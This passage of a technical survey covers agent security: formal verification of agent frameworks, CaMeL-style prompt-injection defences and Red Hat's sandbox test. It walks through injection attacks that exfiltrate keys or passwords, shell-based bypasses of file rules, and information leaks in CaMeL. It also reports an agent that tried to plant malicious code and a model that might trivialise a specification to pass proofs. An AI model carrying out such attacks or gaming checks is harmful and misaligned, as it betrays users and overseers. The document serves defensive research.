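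The guardrail label may understate the protection that the process container provides on Windows. AppContainer is an established boundary, so if the policy is tight and the whole agent runs inside the container, an attacker would need a flaw in Windows, in MXC or in something the agent is allowed to reach to get the login keys. The label is more accurate when the policy is loose or the runtime is left outside the container.

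In June, Microsoft described process isolation as ideal for coding agents because it is fast, but recommended micro-VMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside, citing language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes. A coding agent that installs a package from an unknown author on a laptop full of company source code meets both conditions for a micro-VM, yet the stable release still runs it in a process container by default.

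## PocketFlow: a proof for the agent framework itself

MXC leaves a weak point above the operating system, because the runtime that writes a container's policy may run outside the container. One answer is to prove that the runtime obeys a policy of its own. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. An agent framework is a library for building runtimes. Moon and Varshney know of no earlier formal verification of one.

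The paper's subtitle describes its safety guarantees as "independent of alignment", meaning that the proof holds whether or not the model behaves as its developers intended. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's aims, training or ability, and covers only the code that turns the model's requests into effects.

### A model that may request anything

A PocketFlow developer describes an agent as a graph. Each node does one job, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and labelled arrows lead from it to the nodes that may run next. When a node finishes, it emits an action, and the framework follows the arrow with the matching label. Moon and Varshney verified the dispatch loop, the part of the framework that does this.

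In this version, every request to the loop must be one of four types of action, each with a fixed form. The proof replaces the language model with a "havoc oracle", which may return any action of those types at any moment. A result that holds for the oracle also holds for a model that is careful, confused or following an attacker's instructions.

An action is only a request. When the loop carries it out, the result is a boundary event, which represents an effect crossing from the framework to the outside world. The policy applies to these events:

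- the agent may read a file only if its path is inside a chosen workspace;
- it may call a tool only if the tool is on a list;
- it may take another step only while it is within a fixed limit.

The step limit exists because an agent's output feeds back into its next input. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a loop with no effective bound can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely. Mainstream frameworks already offer such limits. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. PocketFlow's proof shows that no sequence of actions can exceed the limit.

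### From one step to every run

Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny can support large production systems. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how AWS spent four years using it to rebuild the engine that decides whether each request to its cloud is authorized. AWS calls that engine a billion times a second.

The PocketFlow proof compares two transition systems, each consisting of a set of states, the states in which a run may start, and the steps between states. Each step produces an event. The abstract system, M, is a simple description of an agent that obeys the policy. The operational system, I, describes the dispatch loop in more detail, including its history and whether it has halted.

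Write s ~ a if state s of I corresponds to state a of M, and e ~ b if event e of I corresponds to event b of M. The proof has to establish three refinement conditions:

- **R1, the start.** Every starting state of I corresponds to a starting state of M.
- **R2, each step.** If s ~ a and I can move from s to s′ with event e, then M can move from a to some state a′ with an event b, such that s′ ~ a′ and e ~ b.
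- **R3, the policy.** If e ~ b and b satisfies M's policy, then e satisfies I's policy.

Dafny also checks that M produces only events that satisfy its policy. It then follows that every event in every run of I satisfies I's policy, whatever actions the oracle returns. This is the soundness theorem.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. R1 matches the initial state of I with a state of M. Suppose the states still match after n steps. If I takes another step, R2 provides a step of M that keeps the states matched and pairs the new events. Every event of M satisfies the policy, so by R3 the paired event of I does too. Every event in the run of I therefore satisfies the policy.

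The induction takes whatever actions the oracle chose in the run of I and uses the same ones in M, regardless of why the oracle chose them. In this sense, the guarantee is independent of alignment.

### Ten steps in one workspace

Suppose a developer builds a PocketFlow agent to investigate the faulty date parser. Its workspace is the folder /work/parser. It may call two tools, "calendar" and "search", and take at most ten steps. An attacker has planted instructions in one of the project's files, and the model follows them. Its first four requests are:

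| Requested action | Relevant check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read /home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519 | The path is outside /work/parser | Refused |
| Call "send_email" | The tool is not on the list | Refused |
| Read /work/parser/.env | The path is inside /work/parser | Permitted |
| Call "search" with the query "leap year bug hunter2" | The tool is on the list | Permitted |

The loop blocks any request to read the login key or send an email, however the model words it. But the .env file contains "hunter2", the password for the company's test database, and the model has put that password in the search query. Whoever runs the search service can now read it.

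The proof still holds. Its conclusion for this agent comes to three statements:

- every path read starts with /work/parser;
- every tool called is either "calendar" or "search";
- the number of steps is at most ten.

After the search, the list of paths contains only /work/parser/.env, the list of tools contains only "search", and the agent is well within its limit. None of these facts depends on the text of the query, so the theorem would also hold if the agent had searched only for "leap year bug".

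The method could support a stricter policy, since its rules can refer to an action's arguments and to earlier events. A developer could forbid all searches after the agent reads .env, though that would also block harmless ones. A rule that looked for the password in the query would block fewer harmless searches, but the model could evade it by spelling the password backwards. Tracking which data came from the secret file is more promising, but it requires mechanisms that PocketFlow lacks.

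The theorem also expresses the workspace rule as a test of whether the path starts with the workspace's path. If the runtime applied that test to the raw text, it would accept /work/parser/../../home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519, in which each pair of dots leads up one folder. It would also accept a link inside the workspace that pointed to the login key. The developer has to make sure that both the dots and the links are resolved before the check. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, address this more directly in an agent runtime they built at Amazon. They proved that a path given to its file tools can't climb out of the agent's folders, and the runtime doesn't follow links when it opens a file.

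### Two workflows, four runs

Each new agent needs its own two transition systems, policies and proof. Moon and Varshney automated most of this work with AI. Their pipeline, itself a PocketFlow graph, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification and proof. If Dafny rejects the result, the pipeline classifies the failure, has Opus repair the proof, and tries again.

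An AI model that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes it, such as "The agent opens the files that the code opens", which would be easy to prove but useless. Moon and Varshney therefore put an information barrier in the pipeline. The step that writes the safety property has access to a description of the interface and a trusted template, but not the implementation. Later steps have access to the code but can't weaken the property.

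The experiment used two workflows, one in which an agent reads files and one in which an agent looks up documents to answer questions. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times to compare results with and without the barrier. Every path through the workflows passed, and Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to verify each path. A run used between 1.6 million and 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens because the model also had to read the code when it wrote the property.

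These figures suggest that the method takes few resources, at least for small agents. But two workflows are too few to show how often the pipeline succeeds, and PocketFlow has only four types of action, far fewer than most frameworks. Moon and Varshney expect a wider interface to need correspondingly more proof cases, and they name LangChain, a much larger framework, as a natural next test.

### The rule about an empty list

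Dafny can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is worth proving, so the pipeline puts each specification through three quality gates before final verification.

The resolution gate checks that Dafny can parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds. For the vacuity gate, the pipeline removes nearly all the substance from the proof, and the verifier must reject what remains. If an almost empty proof passed, the specification would require almost nothing. For the discrimination gate, an AI model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and the verifier must reject that version too.

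All the specifications passed all three gates, including some with a safety rule that restricted nothing.

The problem arose in the document workflow, where the main risk was that the agent might open a document outside an approved list. The trusted template had fields for file paths and tools, but none for documents. With the barrier in place, the AI model used the tool fields instead. It recorded each opened document as a "tool call" and required it to be on the list of "allowed tools". The names were wrong, but the rule did restrict which documents the agent could open.

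Without the barrier, the model had access to code that treated documents and tools as different things. It left the record of tool calls empty at every step. The safety rule required every recorded tool call to be on the allowed list, and an empty record meets that requirement because it contains no calls to check. Dafny correctly proved the rule, but an implementation that opened forbidden documents could also have satisfied it.

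The gates missed this because they alter the proof but not the main theorem. The rest of the theorem still needed a real proof, so the altered proofs failed as they should. No gate checked whether each safety rule applied to any event that could occur. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a check that requires at least one reachable event for every rule. It would have caught the empty record but not a rule that restricts the wrong thing, so a person still has to compare the specification with the agent's real effects.

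The model doesn't seem to have been trying to cheat, since leaving the field empty was arguably the more literal reading of the template. But a model rewarded for finished proofs might leave it empty on purpose. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) includes in its threat model an AI agent that weakens a specification until it becomes trivial, and counts human review of specifications among its trusted parts. Eisenach and colleagues likewise want someone other than the agent being optimised to control the specification. Lim and colleagues found the same difficulty with software libraries, where choosing the theorem had become harder than proving it.

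### Effects outside the loop

The guarantee for a running agent depends on effect exclusivity, the assumption that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface. In PocketFlow, that interface is the dispatch loop and its four types of action.

This is hard to ensure in ordinary Python, because any code in the same program can open a file or contact a server without going through the loop. Suppose the developer of the date-parser agent adds a crash-reporting library that sends recent text to the library's maker whenever something fails. An attacker's instructions could make the agent read .env and then cause a crash. The password would leave in the crash report without going through the loop, so no boundary event would record it, even though the theorem about the loop would still be true.

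Moon and Varshney list several other things that have to be right:

- the policy, and the correspondence between the two transition systems;
- the parser and connecting code that turn the model's text into actions;
- Dafny's verifier, and the compiler that translates the verified program into Python.

If the parser misreads a request to search as a request to read a file, the loop still checks the resulting action, so the mistake can't break the policy. But a parser that executed part of the model's text as Python would bypass the loop.

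The proof also does not cover the Python that runs. It covers the operational system, which leaves out concurrency, timing and the hardware (an exclusion that seL4's proofs share). Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is reasonable evidence about the compiler, though weaker than the proof.

The paper argues that approaches based on a model's behaviour become harder to verify as models improve, whereas the match between a specification and its code does not. This is sound for effects that go through the loop, because the oracle already includes every action a more capable model could choose. In a deployed agent, however, a more capable model would probably be better at finding flaws in the connecting code or the operating system, and at doing harm with permitted actions. The theorem would still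 hold, but it would probably give less protection.

Moon and Varshney recommend combining the proof with a sandbox. For example, an operating system rule that blocks all network connections except the search tool's would stop the crash report. It would also enforce part of effect exclusivity, which is otherwise only an assumption. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) relies on the same condition for a gate that holds back agents' actions, but enforces it only for network traffic.

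### What a shell does to the guarantee

A shell, a program that runs typed commands, is probably a coding agent's most useful tool. Moon and Varshney warn that including one in the interface "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", which means the agent is only as confined as the shell.

For example, if "shell" is added to the date-parser agent's list of tools, the model can request one shell command that reads the login key, uploads it and repeats the upload a thousand times. The loop treats this as a single call to a listed tool, so the tool rule is satisfied and the step counter goes up by one. The command reads the key without producing a read event, so the workspace rule doesn't apply. All three statements in the theorem remain true, but they are no longer much of a guide to what the agent can do.

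Adding a rule about the text of the command doesn't help much because, as NVIDIA described, the runtime can't control the processes a command starts. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) chose to refuse commands they couldn't model. Their guard checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In one set of simulated attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not determine, such as general shell commands.

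Eisenach and colleagues measured how much refusing the shell reduces performance. Their runtime, L3M, is written in Lean and gives each agent unforgeable tokens for the folders, network addresses and other resources it may use. They tested it on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. L3M scored 41.7% when it had a shell and review of its commands was switched off. Without a shell, it scored 27.0%, using only tools whose effects it could undo or had limited in advance. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 59.5% with the same model and all permission checks bypassed, though Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M for performance.

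So a narrow interface kept about two thirds of the success L3M achieved with a shell. A developer might accept that loss for an agent that handles customers' payments, but probably not for one that repairs code. L3M also offers a shell in a sandbox with no network, and by default a second model reviews its commands. An unsandboxed shell requires a special permission, and Eisenach and colleagues exclude it from their confinement argument.

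*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shell but still checks its effects. The system, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It translates the command's system calls into a short list of actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks them against a policy written in Lean. If the policy allows them, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

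Tether would detect the same shell command's attempt to upload the login key before any data left. It also records which files contain sensitive data, so copying the key into a harmless-looking report first wouldn't avoid detection. System calls don't reveal exactly how a program used its data, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data may have passed between them.

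On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Its scope excludes attacks on the operating system kernel and attacks that break no rule about data or access, such as a deliberate error in the code. It also excludes attacks that act through a database or background service that Tether can't trace, although Tether can block all contact with these. Tether relies on many more trusted parts than PocketFlow does, including the kernel, the tracing software, the file system layer, the proxy and the software that infers the actions.

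### Later verified frameworks

Nobody appears to have published a reply to *Containment Verification*, so its claims have had little outside scrutiny in print. Several groups have since used proofs in similar places, and their results give some idea of how the approach works with more realistic policies.

Sankar and colleagues' guard enforces rules that can refer to earlier events, not just a fixed list of tools. For example, a rule can let a shop's agent exchange an order only after the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. They proved that the guard's decision always matches the formal meaning of the policy. In simulated customer service tasks, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, while guarded agents carried out none. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with a version that explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to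 chance.

Under attack, the guard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in that test had read-only permission, and the fall came largely from tasks that needed to change something. In telecoms, where the legitimate tasks required no changes and so fit the read-only policy, success stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Attacks that needed only a harmful reply to the user, with no tool call, still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer service and travel cases.

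A proof about one policy also has to hold after that policy changes. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows how easily a small change can go wrong. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system uses the first permission on its list that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, so the agent can no longer delete B afterwards but can delete A twice, which the original policy forbade. The paper's Lean-based system checks whether a revision preserves the tasks that worked before. In a test of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that did and none of the other 30.

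Agenra has the same weakness as PocketFlow. A compiled Lean program makes the decisions, but Python carries them out, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. L3M is stricter. Its build rejects any tool that calls the operating system directly, except in a short list of trusted modules, so most of the runtime can't bypass the checks by accident. But the compiler and the build checks are still assumed to be correct. Eisenach and colleagues also proved properties of individual checks, such as that a child agent's permissions never exceed its parent's when it starts. They argue, but have not proved, that these checks together protect the whole runtime. PocketFlow's theorem covers complete runs, but for a much smaller framework with four types of action and no shell.

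## CaMeL: separating privileges inside the agent

Under PocketFlow's theorem, a password could leave in a search query because the rules covered the tool's name, not the origin of the text sent to it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which tracks that origin. It divides an agent into a part that plans and a part that reads untrusted material, much as a browser isolates the process that interprets web pages from the user's files.

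### Why a sandbox can't divide a model

An operating system can keep two programs apart because each has its own memory, but a language model processes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email together at each turn, as one text called the context. Developers can mark where each passage came from and train the model to prioritize some passages, but its output still depends on all of them. Running the model in a micro-VM doesn't separate the request from the email, because both are inside it.

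*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, this is an indirect prompt injection, which NVIDIA considers the main threat to coding agents. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions.

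The assistant is also a confused deputy, because it used its own access to the mailbox on behalf of an attacker who had none. The operating system's access rules allow this, since a permitted program sent an email through a permitted server.

Better training makes models less likely to obey hostile text. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a check which correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to exploit, and they can search for wording that works. CaMeL doesn't rely on a model to recognise hostile text.

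### A program written before the emails arrive

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans without seeing untrusted data, and another reads the data but has no tools. CaMeL adds a program between them and labels on every value. It works in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. From these alone, it writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
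2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable, which the privileged model doesn't see.
3. When the program needs to make sense of free text, the interpreter passes that text to the quarantined model, which can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
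5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels. If the policy refuses, the call doesn't happen.

CaMeL calls its data labels capabilities. A CaMeL capability describes a piece of data and limits where the data may go, whereas a seL4 capability gives a program access to an object.

For the Project X request, the program might look like this:

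```
emails  = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise progress", emails)
manager = look_up_manager()
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

The first line retrieves the attacker's email after the privileged model has finished writing the program. The quarantined model reads the email in the second line and may well follow its instructions, but it has no tool for sending mail. The program has no line that forwards a message to an outside address, and nothing in an email can add one.

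The attacker can still corrupt the summary. If the email causes the quarantined model to write that Project X has been cancelled, the program will send that summary to the manager.

The policy matters when untrusted data supplies an argument. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the summary to the address the client gave in the latest email. An attacker who can forge that email can change the recipient without adding a step to the program. A policy can block private data from being sent to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it. It would also block a genuine new address, because the label doesn't distinguish it from a forged one.

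### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti et al. published in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, Slack messaging, a bank and a travel service. It plants attackers' instructions in the data that the agent's tools return, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it followed the attacker's instructions.

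Debenedetti and colleagues report in the June 2025 version of their paper that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some later work still cites the first version's figure of 67%. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands examined the two attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful against CaMeL. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, a case CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

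Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found a much larger drop in task completion. With the policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 18 with each model. Attacks succeeded in five of 622 completed runs without policies and in none of 588 with them. Banking is a hard test because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents. Even so, anyone quoting CaMeL's success rate should say whether the policies were on.

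The separation stops most attacks even without policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents with five models on a version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of undefended runs on average, and in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL without policies. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

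AgentDojo is becoming a weak test of new models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and injections succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than methods that only filter or rewrite text, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which tested several defences together. Each piece of text that the quarantined model interprets requires another model call.

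### Three protected agents, one unprotected team

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, an assumption that fails when the request comes from another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. They asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider.

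The database agent and the coordinator both handled the text as untrusted data, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinator then put the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that sentence as the user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that stops tool results from entering the instruction channel. No attack in their tests succeeded against the new version, but task success on the maintenance benchmark fell by another 3.2 points. The original failure resembles the problem with stacked certificates, in that each component met its own conditions but the combination broke an assumption that one of them depended on.

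### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL fixes its program before reading anything, which is a severe restriction. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after the previous one finishes. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES shows the planning model a variable name instead of the contents.

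Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the contents. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails contains a meeting request. FIDES can use a quarantined model to get a yes-or-no answer and show the planner only that answer, which is too short to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

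Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but without the feature that restricts answers to a fixed form. Excluding misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks. The checks also made tasks harder to complete. FIDES completed 59% of the office tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, compared with 75% and 93.3% for the ordinary agent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

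The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company deploying FIDES would have to label its fields without knowing the attacks in advance, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack through.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts tool calls without tracking data. A language model turns the user's request into rules about tools and their arguments. For Project X, the rules might allow the agent to search the mailbox and send email only to the manager. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A solver, a program that decides logical questions mechanically, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. Progent applies stricter rules automatically but requires approval for looser ones.

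If the attacker's email gets the model to add an outside address, the solver therefore flags the change. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when set to approve every expansion. The initial rules alone cut it to 2.5%, and having a person review the rules brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which is much less work than confirming every action. But Progent can't stop an attack that stays within its rules, such as making the agent add confidential salaries to the manager's email.

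The tests used different models and tasks, so the rows below don't rank the systems.

| System and test | What the check examines | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2, banking only | Origin and permitted readers of data | 0 of 231 completed runs | 37.5% |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o, all settings | Labels on data and on the planner's context | 0 after manual review | 41–59%, depending on the setting |
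| Progent, GPT-4o, all settings | Tool names and arguments | 1.0% | Similar to the undefended agent |

### From a design argument to a machine-checked proof

CaMeL's central guarantee is that untrusted data can't add a tool call to the program. This follows from its design if the interpreter works correctly, but nobody has checked the interpreter with a proof assistant. CaMeL's policies and the labels on data from each tool also have to be correct.

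FIDES has a mathematical argument for explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent from copying a secret directly to a place where an outsider can see it. An outsider might still infer something about the secret from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive for a useful agent. Progent's solver checks every change to the rules, but not the code that enforces them.

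In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (May 2025), Tallam and Miller proposed modelling CaMeL's interpreter and policy engine in a proof assistant and proving noninterference. They suggested replacing its restricted Python with a smaller language with an exact definition. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

Nobody appears to have published a noninterference proof for CaMeL's own interpreter. Garby and colleagues came closest by building a new language, LLMbda, and proving noninterference for it in Lean. Their theorem concerns probabilities because a language model can answer the same prompt differently. If two runs differ only in their secrets, an observer must have the same chance of seeing each result, apart from differences in whether the run finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent, but not the code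 that contacts the model over the network.

They also found leaks in CaMeL. In a simplified version of one, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never labels the variable as secret. The program can then send an email if the variable is still "rich", which reveals to the recipient that the balance is high. An attacker can't write this program because only the privileged model writes programs, but a noninterference proof has to cover any program the model might write.

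A second leak comes from the loop that retries failed programs. It runs outside the interpreter, so nothing tracks what each failure reveals. If a policy blocks an attempt only when a secret has a certain value, repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. A proof of noninterference would have exposed all three flaws.

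LLMbda's agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, about the same as CaMeL without policies, partly because its programs may "endorse" untrusted values, which means relabelling them as trusted. Endorsement provably can't expose secrets, but it can let false data through. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file with a fraudulent bill, which labels can't distinguish from a real one.

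### Policies, changing plans and side channels

Someone has to write a policy function for each tool CaMeL uses, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of services to accumulate duplicate and inconsistent ones. The right policy also depends on the task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project needs to write only in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write at all, but by then it may have read hostile text that could influence any new policy.

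An agent can't fully plan many tasks in advance. According to Costa and colleagues, about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, require a sequence of actions that depends on what the agent reads. Debugging usually does too, because each error message suggests what to try next, so CaMeL would be a poor fit for repairing the date parser.

A privileged model can defeat the purpose of the restriction. Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools to call. An attacker who controlled the file then controlled the agent, even though every call was in the original program. Less extreme programs also let untrusted data determine which existing branch runs, such as whether to approve or reject an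 invoice.

Side channels also remain. Tallam and Miller describe a program that requests a web page once for each unit of a secret number, so the server's owner can learn the number by counting the requests. Errors and running times can also leak secrets.

Finally, CaMeL needs tools with a clear meaning. A policy can check an email's recipient, but a shell weakens CaMeL's guarantee, as it does PocketFlow's. Both guarantees depend on effect exclusivity.

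### Should an agent count as an operating system?

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the case for internal separation much further. They argue that a coding agent already does an operating system's work by sharing files, processes and network connections among several activities, controlling access to them through tools, and keeping records between sessions. They therefore looked for the protections that operating systems have developed over five decades.

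The researchers listed 116 operating system mechanisms from standard textbooks and searched for the equivalent of each in current agents. Only 11 had a full equivalent, and 65 were missing, including privilege separation, limits on resource use and tamper-proof logs. The paper's title refers to ring 0, the processor mode in which a kernel runs with full authority. They argue that, by default, an agent uses all the user's permissions to carry out whatever its model outputs, whether the user or a web page prompted it. A sandbox reduces those permissions but adds no second level of privilege inside the agent.

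They tested 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. When a file tool blocked a write, the agent could make it through the shell instead. All three agents accepted a forged record in a saved session as a message from the user. Sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions, and stopping a task could leave its process running.

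Defenders of isolation can reply that the count of missing mechanisms doesn't measure risk, since it gives a missing clock and a missing privilege boundary the same weight. Li and colleagues also tested whether boundaries held, not how often attacks succeeded. Their method ignores host sandboxes when judging the agent's interior, so even a perfect sandbox could not improve the score. Yet a virtual machine can limit an agent's memory and processor time, and its host can record network connections in a log the agent can't alter. The shell result also supports NVIDIA's advice to enforce file rules in the operating system.

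Isolation can enforce separation within an agent once a developer has divided it into parts. CaMeL's interpreter and the mail token could run in one virtual machine, and the software that opens attachments in another. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the attachment software would then control a machine without the token. The interpreter would still need policies on which values may cross between the machines, because a hypervisor doesn't track whether an address came from the user or from the attacker's email.

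## Harm through permitted access: Red Hat's test and the AISI incident

A hypervisor or network filter limits an agent to the access someone has granted it, but the agent can still do plenty of harm within that access. In July 2026 Red Hat, which sells Linux and container software to businesses, demonstrated this by attacking the same coding agent behind different protections. That month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that an agent in one of its tests had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project without breaking out of its sandbox.

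### One agent in three pods

Red Hat ran its test on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, using three pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes manages and usually holds one container. Each pod had the same agent, OpenCode, with the same settings and the same language model, Gemma4-31b. Only the protection differed:

- a Kata micro-VM with no filter on outgoing traffic;
- an ordinary container with NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox;
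- OpenShell inside a Kata micro-VM.

OpenShell limits the files and kernel functions a program can use. It also sends network requests through a proxy, which in this test allowed only requests to the server running the model. A separate pod acted as the attacker's server and logged whatever it received.

For the first attack, Red Hat wrote an innocuous code change and hid a prompt injection in its description, instructing the reviewer to collect the agent's environment variables and send them to a supposed compliance dashboard. Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, often include keys. Red Hat assumed that a model will sometimes obey such an instruction, so it skipped the model and ran the upload command directly in each pod.

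The second attack used a known Linux kernel flaw that already had a fix. The flaw lets a program alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file it only has permission to read. Containers started from the same image can share that copy. Red Hat targeted a harmless text file, then read the same file in a new container on the same machine to see whether the change had spread.

| Protection | Upload of environment variables | Kernel exploit |
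|---|---|---|
| Micro-VM only | Attacker received the data | File unchanged |
| OpenShell only | Proxy refused the request | File changed, including in the new container |
| Both | Proxy refused the request | File unchanged |

Red Hat labels the successful exploit "host compromised", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The test showed that code in one container could change data that another container reads. Red Hat points out that an attacker might use the flaw to alter a program that another container is about to run, or even OpenShell's own software, which shares the kernel with the agent. This is plausible, but the test only changed a text file.

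The test used two attacks and three pods, so it is a demonstration rather than a measurement. It doesn't show how often the model would have followed the injected instruction. Red Hat sells the micro-VM layer and had argued for combining it with OpenShell before running the test. It chose attacks that suited this argument, since each targets something that one of the two products was never meant to handle. The comparison is a little unfair to the micro-VM, because an ordinary Kubernetes rule on outgoing connections could probably have blocked the upload without OpenShell.

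The network policy was also unusually strict, since the agent could reach only its model. Such an agent would struggle to fix the date parser if the fix required a new package, and Red Hat didn't measure how much useful work the agent could do in each pod. Red Hat has published its scripts and attack files, so others could repeat the test with a longer list of approved addresses.

### What each layer can see

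The micro-VM could not stop the upload because, at that level, it looked like ordinary network use. A program inside the virtual machine opened a connection and sent data through the virtual network card, as it would to download a library. OpenShell's proxy could not stop the kernel exploit either, because the exploit involved no network traffic.

The proxy had more information about the upload. Its refusal message recorded the request type, server address and path. The proxy refused the request because the address wasn't on the list, regardless of whether a person, a script or a hijacked model had made it.

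An attacker can get around a list of allowed addresses by using one that is on it. For example, if the date-parser agent may use a code-hosting site, an injected instruction could make it post a secret key in a public comment there. The table is an inference from how each layer works in a typical design.

| Layer | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Memory ownership, device access, network packets | Which task the packets belong to |
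| Operating system | Processes, files opened, connections | Whether the user wanted the key read |
| Egress filter | Destination, and the comment itself if the filter decrypts traffic | Where the text of the comment came from |
| Agent runtime | User's request, tool name, arguments | What a command does after it starts |
| Code-hosting site | Account, access token, text of the comment | What the user asked the agent to do |

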